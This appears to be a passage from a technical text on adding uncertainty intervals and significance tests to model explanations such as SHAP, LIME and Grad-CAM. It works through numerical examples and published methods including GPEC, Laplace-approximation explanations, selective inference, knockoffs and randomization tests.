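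Suppose a version of SHAP adds the features in one random order per run. For the applicant at (1, 1), savings adds 0.2 to the lender's output if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second. If it comes first in 16 of 30 runs and second in 14, the mean attribution is 0.293 and the standard deviation is 0.101. The interval is then 0.293 ± 0.038, or 0.255 to 0.331, which contains the Shapley value of 0.3.

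A bootstrap interval needs no formula. A computer draws 30 scores with replacement from the 30 recorded scores, takes their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means forms the interval, which here is about 0.26 to 0.33. This requires no further model calls. Resampling the training data and retraining is also a bootstrap, but it measures how explanations vary between models.

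These intervals describe the average over many runs. In this example, a single run gives either 0.2 or 0.4, and both values lie outside the interval. A wrapper that showed the first run's map with an interval from all 30 runs would therefore put the score outside the error bar. The wrapper should either show the mean or give a range for single runs, which here is 0.2 to 0.4.

More runs cannot remove an explainer's bias. Random masking gives a score of 0.45 to an input that the lender's model ignores and whose contribution is therefore zero. When each run has 100 masks that leave this input visible, the score has a standard deviation of 0.038 between runs. The table shows intervals centred on the long-run average.

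| Runs | 95% interval | Correct contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.436 to 0.464 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.446 to 0.454 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.449 to 0.451 | 0 |

If an attribution method is biased, repeated runs narrow the interval around the wrong value. Comparing runs cannot reveal the bias because every run shares it, but changing the input that the method ignored and running the model again would.

Some explainers compute their own intervals. BayesLIME replaces LIME's linear fit with a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each coefficient a probability distribution. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) proposes EAGLE, which uses the same regression but selects the perturbations expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Neither method is a wrapper, because the intervals come from the regression itself and neither method can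 produce them for a Grad-CAM map. EAGLE's theoretical guarantee assumes that the model's output is linear apart from random noise, so it does not cover the error from fitting a linear function to a nonlinear model.

### Explanations from a distribution over models

Another construction carries uncertainty about a network's weights into its explanations. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a general procedure that works with any explainer:

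1. Choose a probability distribution over the network's weights.
2. Draw S sets of weights from it.
3. Run the base explainer on each resulting network, for the same input and class.
4. Summarize the S maps by their mean, variance or percentiles, or by listing the features that score above a threshold in most of them.

The distribution can come from several sources. A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, so it requires retraining and is more than a wrapper. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units each time the network runs. The Laplace approximation needs only the trained network and its training data. It centers a normal distribution on the trained weights, narrow for weights that strongly affect the training loss and wide for the others.

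In the version that Chen and colleagues use, each weight has variance 1/(sF + 100), where F estimates how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes. They set the scale factor s to 1.75 × 10¹⁰ so that the sampled networks' confidence matched the confidence observed on validation data. For a weight with F = 10⁻⁶, this reduces the standard deviation from 0.1 at s = 1 to 0.0075. The width of the attribution intervals therefore depends on a number chosen to calibrate the predictions, and calibrating predictions does not guarantee well-calibrated explanations.

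A companion paper, *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026), applies the method to a trained classifier of power-grid voltage disturbances. The base explainer is occlusion, which blanks out a short stretch of the signal and records the drop in the class probability. In one example, three sampled networks all correctly recognize a voltage sag combined with flicker, but their maps differ markedly. In the reported results, the maps also spread further apart when the signal is noisy or comes from field recordings instead of the synthetic training data. The spread therefore increases on unfamiliar inputs, but a wide spread does not imply that the deployed network's own map is wrong.

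The percentile bands have a precise guarantee. If the S sampled scores and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next score falls between the kth and ℓth smallest with probability at least

(ℓ − k)/(S + 1)

With 20 draws, the range from the lowest score to the highest is guaranteed to cover a new draw with probability 19/21, or about 90%. Guaranteeing 95% coverage requires 39 draws. When Chen and colleagues built bands from 20 dropout draws, the nominal 90% band contained 82% of new draws, as their reference calculation predicted for such a small sample. They note that this figure measures coverage of further draws from the same distribution, not of an ideal explanation.

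They also bound the error of the mean map, compared with the mean under the exact posterior, the distribution over weights that follows from the prior and the training data. For a map with N scores between 0 and 1, the largest error in any score is, with probability at least 1 − p, no more than

W + √(ln(2N/p)/(2S))

W is the distance between the approximate distribution of explanations and the exact one. More draws reduce the second term but leave W unchanged, just as more runs leave an explainer's bias unchanged. With 20 draws for a 640-sample signal, the second term is 0.50 at 95% confidence, half the possible range of a score. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2,030 draws.

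If the base explainer uses random sampling, the spread of attributions reflects both uncertainty about the model and randomness in the explainer. Suppose the lender considers its own model and the retrained version, 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₁x₂, equally likely. SHAP with one random order assigns savings an attribution of 0.2 or 0.4 for the first model and 0.3 or 0.5 for the second. The total variance is 0.0125, of which 0.0025 comes from the difference between the models and 0.01, or 80%, from the random order. Running the explainer several times on each model would separate the two parts. In their LIME experiments, Chen and colleagues ran the explainer once per sampled network, so they measured only the total variance.

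### Showing the original map or the average

Once a wrapper has maps from several models, it can annotate the deployed model's map with intervals around the scores, or it can replace that map with the average. For the lender's two models, replacing the deployed model's Integrated Gradients map, (0.7, 0.3), with the average, (0.65, 0.35), raises the infidelity from 0.0067 to 0.0083.

The average explanation is correct if the lender bases decisions on the two models' average output. Integrated Gradients is linear, so its explanation of that combined model is exactly (0.65, 0.35). But Chen and colleagues note that for nonlinear explainers such as Grad-CAM and LIME, the average explanation generally differs from the explanation of the average model. Taking absolute values causes the same problem. If income has a slope of +1 in one model and −1 in the other, the average absolute slope is 1, but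 the combined model doesn't respond to income.

Chen and colleagues tested averaging on 7,500 synthetic voltage signals with known disturbance locations, comparing one network's occlusion map with the mean map from an ensemble of five. For eight of the 15 disturbance types, the disturbance covers nearly the whole signal, so almost any map scores well. For the other seven, averaging raised the overlap between the highest-scoring samples and the disturbance from 0.257 to 0.299. The overlap rose for five types and fell for two. On a second measure, the share of the total score that falls inside the disturbance, the mean map did worse than the single network's map (0.147 compared with 0.173).

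Both measures compare the map with the physical disturbance, not with the network's behaviour, so they assess plausibility. Averaging over models did not make the maps stable either. When the researchers added strong noise to the signals (a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels), the mean maps from before and after had a correlation of only 0.11 on the seven harder types.

### GPEC and the shape of the decision boundary

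A single model's explanations can also supply an interval, based on how well they predict one another. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, propose GPEC (Gaussian Process Explanation Uncertainty) for this purpose. Their reasoning is that if a classifier's decision boundary winds sharply near an applicant, the explanations of similar applicants are poor guides to this one. The wrapper has five steps:

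1. Run the base explainer on N training inputs. If it uses random sampling, repeat the runs to estimate the variance σ² of each score.
2. Find points on the decision boundary, where the classifier's output is 1/2.
3. Measure the distance d between each pair of boundary points along the boundary, and convert it to a similarity, exp(−λd).
4. Define the similarity of two inputs as the average similarity between boundary points near one and boundary points near the other, with closer points weighted more heavily.
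5. Use these similarities in a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a variance with every prediction.

A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to two inputs. With λ = 1, two boundary points connected by a straight stretch of length 1 have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary between them winds over a length of 3, the similarity falls to 0.05.

With one training input, and with similarities scaled so that every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, the predicted variance for a new input is

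1 − k²/(1 + σ²)

where k is the similarity between the two inputs. The variance is 0.19 for k = 0.9 and 0.75 for k = 0.5, if the explainer has no sampling noise. A noise variance of 0.1 raises the first figure to 0.26.

Neither this formula nor the general one contains the explanation scores, so with the kernel settings fixed, GPEC gives every deterministic explainer the same variance at a given input. For example, the constant explanation (0.5, 0.5) would get an interval of the same width as the one for Integrated Gradients. GPEC runs the model only to locate the boundary, and it never compares a feature's score with how the model's output changes when that feature changes.

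Hill and colleagues prove that bending a piecewise linear boundary lowers the kernel similarity between any two inputs, and conclude that GPEC's uncertainty rises. That conclusion does not follow from the theorem alone, because bending the boundary also lowers the unscaled similarity of an input to itself, and the variance formula subtracts from that value. If every similarity halved and there were no sampling noise, the variance would also halve.

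Their experiments support the intended behaviour more directly. They trained classifiers with increasing regularization, which penalizes complexity and should smooth the boundary, and recorded the average uncertainty:

| Dataset | GPEC, no penalty → strongest penalty | BayesSHAP, no penalty → strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 1.573 → 1.158 | 0.037 → 0.037 |
| Online Shoppers | 0.209 → 0.092 | 0.031 → 0.031 |
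| German Credit | 2.665 → 0.250 | 0.019 → 0.018 |
| MNIST | 0.236 → 0.078 | 0.025 → 0.008 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.378 → 0.063 | 0.030 → 0.007 |

BayesSHAP, a version of SHAP with its own Bayesian intervals, hardly responded on the three tabular datasets but responded on the images. GPEC's uncertainty fell only from 0.029 to 0.028 on CIFAR-10. Another test used an artificial boundary that oscillates rapidly near its centre. GPEC's uncertainty was highest in that region, while BayesSHAP, BayesLIME and a Gaussian process without the boundary kernel did not detect it.

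Once trained, GPEC took 0.11 seconds for 100 Census explanations, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP. The 0.11 seconds excludes sampling the boundary, which happens once during training.

The main experiments show that GPEC measures the complexity of the classifier. They don't compare its uncertainty with infidelity or any other measure of faithfulness, even though an explanation can be accurate near a complicated decision boundary.

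### Sets for the best possible model

Some users want an explanation of the process that produced the data, not of the trained model. For example, a researcher might use a model only to find out which chemical properties affect the quality of wine. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) constructs sets of explanations for this purpose. They target the explanation of the best possible model, the one with the lowest expected loss on new data. The paper's three methods, which it calls wrappers, accept existing explainers, but all require access to many models and two train new ones.

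The frequentist method needs no prior beliefs about the model. It assumes that, with probability 95%, every model's average loss on the training data is within ε of its expected loss. Let f* be the best possible model and f̂ the one with the lowest training loss. Then

training loss of f* ≤ expected loss of f* + ε ≤ expected loss of f̂ + ε ≤ training loss of f̂ + 2ε

The best model is therefore among those whose training loss is within 2ε of the minimum. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest score that the explainer gives to any of these models. To find the endpoints, Marx and colleagues train models to minimize

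λ × (feature's score) + (1 − λ) × (training loss)

for a range of λ, then repeat this with the sign of the score reversed. The search may miss the most extreme model, so the interval can be too narrow. The 95% guarantee holds only if the search finds the true endpoints.

The Bayesian method draws models from the exact posterior, explains each one and takes percentiles of the scores. A third method needs only a prior, so it can be used when the exact posterior can't be sampled. It draws models from the prior, uses each one to generate new labels for the real inputs, trains a new model on those labels, and measures the gap between the explanations of the drawn model and the trained one. It then uses a high percentile of these gaps, chosen by conformal calibration, as the margin around the explanation of the model trained on the real data.

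Marx and colleagues compared the methods on 100 artificial linear models with three features, two of them with a correlation of 0.99. For each model, they generated 100 examples and built intervals for the features' Shapley scores. The naive method refitted a linear model 100 times and used the spread of the resulting scores to build the intervals.

| Method | Coverage (target 95%) | Average width |
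|---|---|---|
| Naive refitting | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |

Naive refitting produced narrow intervals that missed the correct score about half the time. In one example, the refitted models consistently underestimated the importance of a feature that was strongly correlated with another, so further refitting would not have helped. The Bayesian method depends heavily on its prior. When the researchers gave it the wrong prior mean, its coverage fell to 75.1%, while the conformal method's coverage rose to 98.7%.

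An uncertainty interval that contains the best possible model's attribution score can miss the deployed model's score. Suppose the best possible lending model would give savings a score of 0.4, and the interval is 0.35 to 0.45. If the deployed model's Integrated Gradients score for savings is 0.3, it lies outside the interval even though it is the correct score for that model.

Ren, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Model?*, apply the frequentist method to glioma, a type of brain tumour. They trained a U-Net, a network that outlines regions in an image, on BraTS 2024 GoAT, a public collection of brain scans. An MRI examination produces several kinds of image of the same brain, called contrasts. They used Shapley values to measure how much each contrast contributed to outlining each part of the tumour, then compared the rankings of contrasts with those from clinical protocols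 and annotators.

Their naive intervals came from the networks trained during cross-validation, and they report that using these intervals could give inconclusive or misleading results about agreement with clinicians. The frequentist intervals correlated moderately with the annotators' consensus. This correlation is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness to the trained U-Net, and it doesn't test coverage because nobody knows the best possible model for real scans. Ren and colleagues say their intervals guarantee coverage, but they approximate the endpoints with the same kind of search as Marx and colleagues, so an incomplete search could invalidate that guarantee.

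### Does uncertainty pick out unfaithful explanations?

If unfaithful explanations tended to have high uncertainty, a user could discard the uncertain ones. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) tests a version of this idea that uses the model's uncertainty about its prediction instead of attribution intervals. The method works with any explainer and measures this uncertainty before computing an explanation, for example by the variance of the predicted probability across the trees of a random forest. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the method either withholds the explanation or sends the input to a more thorough explainer.

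Gating can save a good deal of computation. If an uncertainty estimate takes m model calls, an explanation takes d, and the gate withholds a share ν of the explanations, then gating uses m/d + (1 − ν) times as many calls as explaining everything. With 50 calls for dropout and 5,000 for LIME, withholding half of the explanations reduces the number of calls to 51%.

The evidence about stability is fairly strong. Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to inputs and measured how well each explanation kept its ranking of features, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings. The table shows the average τ before and after withholding the half of the explanations with the highest uncertainty.

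| Dataset | Random forest with SHAP | Neural network with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | 0.740 → 0.777 | 0.747 → 0.725 |
| Dry Bean | 0.821 → 0.937 | 0.635 → 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 → 0.965 | 0.751 → 0.811 |

Stability improved in five of the six cases and got slightly worse in the other. An explanation counted as stable if its τ was at least 0.7. For the random forest on Wine Quality, the reported precision and recall imply that about 64% of all explanations were stable, compared with 73.5% of those that passed the gate. The gate also withheld 43% of the stable ones. The stable share rose from about 81% on Dry Bean and 88% on Rice to nearly 100% on both.

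Part of this improvement may come from detecting the noise itself. The test mixed ten noise levels and measured uncertainty on the noisy inputs, so the gate could do well by rejecting the noisiest copies. A second test avoids this problem because it groups inputs by uncertainty before adding noise, then compares 50 inputs per group at the same noise level. Explanations in the high-uncertainty group were much less stable on all three datasets.

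The test on images of tomato leaves is less informative. Average uncertainty and average stability had a rank correlation of −1.0 across seven noise levels, but any quantity that rises steadily with noise would give the same result, even if it could not identify which individual explanations were unstable.

The evidence about faithfulness is weaker. Mikriukov and colleagues took the 50 inputs with the lowest uncertainty, the 50 with the highest and 50 at random. In each input, they set between one and five of SHAP's highest-ranked features to their medians in the training data and measured the squared change in the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of a class's probability to that of its alternative). The log-odds changed much more for the low-uncertainty inputs, and they concluded that the explanations for those inputs were more faithful.

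But the output can also change more just because the replaced feature contributed more. Take a model with log-odds of 3x₁ + x₂ and medians of 0, so that the exact contributions are 3x₁ and x₂. An applicant at (1, 1) has contributions of 3 and 1, and one at (0.1, 0.1) has contributions of 0.3 and 0.1. Replacing the top feature with its median gives a squared change of 9 for the first applicant and 0.09 for the second, a hundredfold difference even though both explanations are perfectly faithful. The second applicant is also closer to the decision boundary. If the two coefficients varied slightly and equally across an ensemble, that applicant's predicted probability would have the higher variance.

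Comparing the change with the effect of removing random features from the same input would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't describe such a control. Infidelity would be a more direct measure, and it would be zero on the log-odds for both applicants' explanations.

The paper's other test of explanation quality added random noise features to the data and retrained the models. For low-uncertainty inputs, SHAP assigned a larger share of its scores to the original features. Mikriukov and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better explanations. But a model can learn to use noise features by accident, and if it relies on them more for uncertain inputs, a faithful explanation should give them more weight there. The experiment cannot show whether SHAP wrongly credits the noise features or the model uses them.

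## Testing whether attributions exceed chance

Some wrappers attach a p-value to a score or a highlighted region. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some null hypothesis is true. A test at the 5% level is valid if it rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, and its power is the probability that it rejects a false one.

A valid p-value can be irrelevant to faithfulness. Depending on the test, the null hypothesis may concern the image's pixels, the population the data came from, networks with random weights, or one model's response to changes in one input. Only the last of these directly concerns whether the model relies on a feature.

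### Testing a region on the image that selected it

Suppose a heatmap highlights part of a brain scan, and a researcher tests whether that part looks different from healthy tissue. Noise that brightens some pixels can cause the heatmap to highlight them, and the test then counts the same noise as evidence of a difference. Statisticians call this double dipping. The usual remedy is to select a hypothesis on one half of the data and test it on the other. But Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, point out that data splitting cannot evaluate an individual instance, such as a single scan.

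Testing a pixel because the explainer highlighted it can raise the false positive rate. Suppose the pixel's value is standard normal noise, and the explainer highlights it whenever the value exceeds 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. In an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, a value above 1.645 is significant. Only 5% of all such pixels pass that threshold, but 32% of the highlighted ones do.

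Selective inference corrects this by comparing the highlighted pixel only with noise that the explainer would also have highlighted. For a value of 2.1, the ordinary p-value is 0.018, and the selective p-value is 0.018/0.159 = 0.11. A highlighted pixel is now significant only if its value is at least 2.41. The correction reduces power. If the pixel's true mean is 2 instead of 0, the ordinary test rejects the null hypothesis for 76% of highlighted pixels and the selective test for 40%.

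*Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) applies this idea to CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. It compares the mean pixel value in the highlighted region with the mean in the same region of a reference image, such as a healthy person's scan. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) represents recordings of brain activity as a graph, in which each node is a short stretch of signal from one sensor. It instead compares the mean signal in highlighted nodes with the mean in the other nodes. Both papers assume that each measured value is a true signal plus Gaussian noise of known variance, and both test the null hypothesis that the two true means are equal.

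The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the difference between the two observed means.
2. Vary this difference while keeping everything else about the input fixed, which moves the input along a straight line.
3. Find every point on the line at which the network would highlight the same region.
4. Compute the p-value from the normal distribution restricted to those points.

The third step is possible because many networks are piecewise linear, including those built from convolutions, max-pooling and ReLU units. Along the line, each heatmap score follows a series of straight segments, so a computer can solve for the exact points where the score crosses the highlighting threshold. Nishino and colleagues add that linear pieces can closely approximate a sigmoid function, but that some components of graph transformers are much harder to handle. In practice, the procedure is far from method-agnostic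 because it depends on the internals of both the network and the explainer.

A simpler calculation, called over-conditioning, uses only the segment that contains the observed input. This keeps the test valid but reduces its power. In the one-pixel example, a value of 3 has a selective p-value of 0.0085, but if the segment runs from 2.8 to 3.2, the over-conditioned p-value is 0.35. Searching the whole line avoids this loss of power but takes longer. Shiraishi and colleagues shorten the search by calculating upper and lower bounds on the p-value along the way and stopping once both are on the same side of 0.05.

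### False positives and power

Miwa and colleagues generated 1,000 images of noise at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. At the 5% level, the ordinary test produced too many false positives, while the selective and over-conditioned tests controlled the rate. A Bonferroni correction also controlled it. This correction multiplies the p-value by the number of possible hypotheses, here the 2ⁿ regions an explainer could highlight among n pixels. On 256-pixel images with a real signal, the selective test had the highest power and Bonferroni the lowest.

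Nishino and colleagues found the same pattern in graphs of 32 to 256 nodes. Each node can be highlighted, non-highlighted or neither, so their Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by 3ⁿ for a graph of n nodes. Even with 32 nodes, the two means must then differ by about 8.5 standard errors to be significant, so the corrected test's false-positive rate was almost zero. With non-Gaussian noise, the selective test's error rate stayed close to 5%.

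Miwa and colleagues illustrate the correction with brain scans. They also use a stricter null hypothesis, that every pixel in the region has the same true value as in the reference image.

| Scan | Null hypothesis | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour | Equal means | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Tumour | Equal means | 0.00 | 0.0002 |
| No tumour | Every pixel equal | 0.03 | 0.46 |
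| Tumour | Every pixel equal | 0.00 | 0.0015 |

The ordinary test gives a significant result for all four scans, including the two without a tumour. The selective test is correct for all four, but four examples cannot establish an error rate for real scans.

### A region can be significant and irrelevant to the model

These tests compare parts of images, so a significant result does not imply that the model used the region. In the classifier that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built, the bottom 54 rows of the image have no effect on the output, but Grad-CAM still highlights animals there. A test against a photograph without an animal could correctly find that the region differs, even though the model doesn't use it. The tests can also miss a region that the model does use. If a network recognizes a striped pattern whose average brightness matches the reference, the means are equal and the test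 will usually not detect a difference. Comparing every pixel could detect the stripes, but it would still not test whether the network uses them.

Nishino and colleagues emphasize that their guarantee needs no assumptions about the network's training. It therefore holds for a network with random weights, and it would also hold for an explainer that highlights the left half of every image. That explainer always selects the same region, so there is no selection bias to correct, and the region will tend to be significant whenever it really differs from the reference.

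*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to microscope slides of tissue. The network divides a slide into patches and gives each one an attention score, which pathologists often read as a sign of diagnostic importance. The wrapper compares a high-attention patch with a representative of the most similar patches of normal tissue. Because the data determine both patches, the p-value has to account for both selections. Hashimoto and colleagues report that the test controlled false positives on synthetic data and data built from handwritten digits, and had more power than an over-conditioned version.

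One motivation for the test is that staining artifacts can attract attention. But a significant result doesn't rule out an artifact, because a stain that is missing from the normal patches would also make the selected patch different. The test is better suited to checking whether a patch is unusual than to explaining why the network classified the slide as cancer.

### Knockoffs and the false discovery rate

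Knockoffs test a null hypothesis about the population. A feature is null if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. For the lender, savings would be null if people with the same income repaid equally often regardless of how much they had saved.

The method generates a synthetic copy of each feature without using the outcome. The copies must have a strong symmetry: swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. The copy of savings is therefore related to income in the same way as savings, but it adds no information about repayment. One then trains a model on the features and copies together and computes, for each feature,

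W = (importance of the feature) − (importance of its copy)

For a null feature, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. For a target rate q, the method finds the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every feature with W ≥ t. Suppose ten features have W values of 5.1, 4.4, 3.9, 3.2, 2.7, 2.2, −1.4, 1.1, −0.8 and 0.5, and q is 0.2. At t = 2.2 the ratio is 1/6, or 0.17, and every smaller threshold gives a ratio above 0.2, so the method selects the first six features.

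The method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that are null, counted as zero when nothing is selected. The method's estimate of this share has a numerator of at least 1, so a target of 0.2 requires at least five selections and a target of 0.1 requires at least ten. The lender has only two features, so the method could never select either of them at these targets.

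The guarantee also requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. Sawaya (2025) notes in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* that researchers who estimate this distribution need a further argument to justify the guarantee. Sawaya also describes DeepPINK, a version for neural networks in which the network takes each feature and its copy as paired inputs. A lender would have to train a new network to use DeepPINK, so it is not a wrapper around the existing model.

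Sawaya's own method splits the data instead of using copies. In each split, it sums a network's gradients over many examples to get one score per feature, then combines the scores across splits. The guarantee is approximate and improves as the number of features grows. It assumes a symmetry that excludes discrete values and some correlations. It holds at any training step fixed in advance, even an early one when the network still predicts badly.

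Knockoffs and Sawaya's method both concern the link between features and outcomes in the data. If savings help predict repayment but the deployed model ignores them, selecting savings is a true discovery even though a faithful attribution would be zero. Selecting an application's serial number is a false discovery, but a faithful explanation must include it if the model has accidentally learned to use it. Both methods also produce one list of features for the whole dataset, which cannot explain why the model refused a particular applicant. Sawaya also points out that a method that selects nothing has a false discovery rate of zero.

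### Comparing a trained network with randomized ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that explanation methods need a similar control, because some produce plausible results even for networks with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues found for certain heatmaps. It proposes the following test:

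1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits a network, such as the correlation between attribution scores and the measured effects of changing the features.
2. Explain the trained network and compute T.
3. Randomize the network's weights B times, run the same explainer on each randomized network, and compute T again.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of randomized networks with T at least as large) / (B + 1).

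With B randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. If one of 20 randomized networks matches the trained one, p is 2/21, or 0.095.

The formula is valid if the B + 1 values of T are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, which makes each equally likely to be the largest if there are no ties. This requires treating all the networks the same way. Suppose a researcher tries ten explainer settings on the trained network and reports the best, but uses one fixed setting for each of the 20 randomized networks. If the null hypothesis is true and the settings give independent results, the best of the ten beats all 20 with probability 10/30, so the false-positive rate is 33% instead of 4.8%. To avoid this, the researcher must run the same search on every randomized network.

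A significant result shows that the explanation fits the trained network better than it typically fits a randomized one, which is different from showing that it is faithful. In a linear model, the gradient predicts the effect of every change exactly, whether the weights are trained or random. The correlation in step 1 is therefore 1 for every network, so p is also 1 even though the explanation is perfectly faithful. The test is best suited to claims that an explanation reveals something the network has learned.

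Dead-salmon artifacts can remain even if the test randomizes all the weights. At the 5% level, the test can still find a significant explanation for a random network up to 5% of the time, so the paper's claim that no such artifacts can remain is too strong.

The paper's experiments use probes rather than attribution maps. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, identified the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. Much of the part-of-speech information was already present in the representations of individual words, so it remained even when the layers were random. To measure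 what the later layers contribute, a researcher can keep the word representations intact and randomize only the layers after them. The null hypothesis depends on what the researcher randomizes, and the paper recommends reporting this choice.

### Replacing a feature and running the model again

A test of whether the model relies on a feature for one input has to change that feature and observe the output. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, do this for a fixed model whose output f lies between 0 and 1. To test feature j, the user also chooses a set C of other features to keep at their observed values. The null hypothesis is that the model's output has the same distribution whether or not feature j is fixed at its observed value too. The test has three steps:

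1. Fix j and the features in C, draw the remaining features L times from their distribution given the fixed ones, and average the model's outputs.
2. Repeat this K times with only the features in C fixed, so that j varies as well.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of averages from step 2 that are at least as large as the one from step 1) / (K + 1).

This test detects features that raise the output, and replacing f with 1 − f detects features that lower it. Unlike the test on a brain scan, it has no double-dipping problem if it uses fresh random draws, because the applicant and the model are both fixed. A user can therefore choose which feature to test based on how large its attribution looked.

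For the lender's applicant at (1, 1), let j be savings and C be income. With both features fixed, the output is 1. With only income fixed, each draw gives 1 if savings are 1 and 0.6 if savings are 0. The table shows the p-value for a large K.

| Share of similar people with savings of 1 | Draws averaged, L | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.03 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.02 |

Removing this applicant's savings lowers the output by 0.4 in every row. The p-value varies because it depends on how common the applicant's savings are and on how many draws the test averages. The test uses only the order of the averages, so each p-value would be the same if savings raised the output by 0.0004 instead of 0.4. A significant feature can therefore have a negligible effect. Teneggi and colleagues note that as L grows, any positive average contribution gives the smallest possible p-value, 1/(K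 + 1).

They also connect the test to Shapley values. Take L = 1, and let γ be the average increase in output when feature j joins the set C. Because outputs lie between 0 and 1, an average increase of γ requires the output to rise with probability at least γ. A draw from step 2 therefore matches or exceeds the one from step 1 with probability at most 1 − γ, which gives

expected p-value ≤ 1 − γK/(K + 1)

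Combining the tests for all possible sets C gives a single test of whether feature j matters alongside at least one of them. Its expected p-value is at most 2(1 − φK/(K + 1)), where φ is the Shapley value. To guarantee an expected p-value of 0.05, φ must be at least 0.975, nearly the full range of the output. Teneggi and colleagues open with a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, and ask which a doctor should report. The bounds for these values run from 1.3 to 1.7. No p-value exceeds 1, so the bounds are uninformative and a user has to run the tests.

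Drawing realistic replacements can be difficult because it requires the distribution of the missing features given the others, which for images means a good generative model. The number of sets C also doubles with each additional feature. An earlier method, the Interpretability Randomization Test, avoids that growth by keeping all the other features fixed. According to Miwa and colleagues, its inventors limited the number of tests by considering only image regions that a human expert or an object detector had picked out.

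### Correcting for many features

If a model ignores 100 features and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about five of them will look significant by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. It sorts the m p-values, compares the kth smallest with 0.05 × k/m, finds the largest k for which the p-value is no higher than this limit, and selects the first k features. For eight features:

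| Rank k | p-value | Limit, 0.05 × k/8 | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.01875 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.03125 | No |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.0375 | No |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.04375 | No |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.05 | No |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects four features. Testing without a correction would select five, and Bonferroni, which applies a limit of 0.00625 to every feature, would select one. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, so it may not hold when features are strongly related.

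A randomization test may not produce p-values small enough for the correction. Suppose a wrapper compares each pixel's score in a 224 × 224 image with the same pixel's scores in 100 randomized networks. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so the procedure selects either nothing or at least 9,936 pixels, about a fifth of the image. A Bonferroni correction would require about a million randomized networks to select a single pixel.

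It takes less computation to compare each pixel's score with the largest score anywhere in each randomized map. If the complete maps are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, this limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, and 19 randomized networks are enough.

### Setting non-significant scores to zero

Some wrappers use p-values to edit the map, replacing every non-significant score with zero. For example, a linear model might have three features that contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original map might show these contributions exactly. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.03, thresholding at 0.05 changes the map to (0.5, 0, 0.2).

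| Measure | Original map | Thresholded map |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores (the output changes by 1) | 1 | 0.7 |
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0.03 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Every measure gets worse. The deletion and insertion results change because thresholding moved the second-largest contribution to last place. They would have stayed the same if it had removed only the smallest score. Stability can also fall, because a tiny change in the input might move a p-value from 0.049 to 0.051 and turn a score of 0.2 into zero.

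For infidelity there is a general formula. Let e be the original map's error for a perturbation, and let r be the part of its predicted output change that came from the deleted scores. Thresholding changes the error to e − r, so infidelity changes by

E[r²] − 2E[er]

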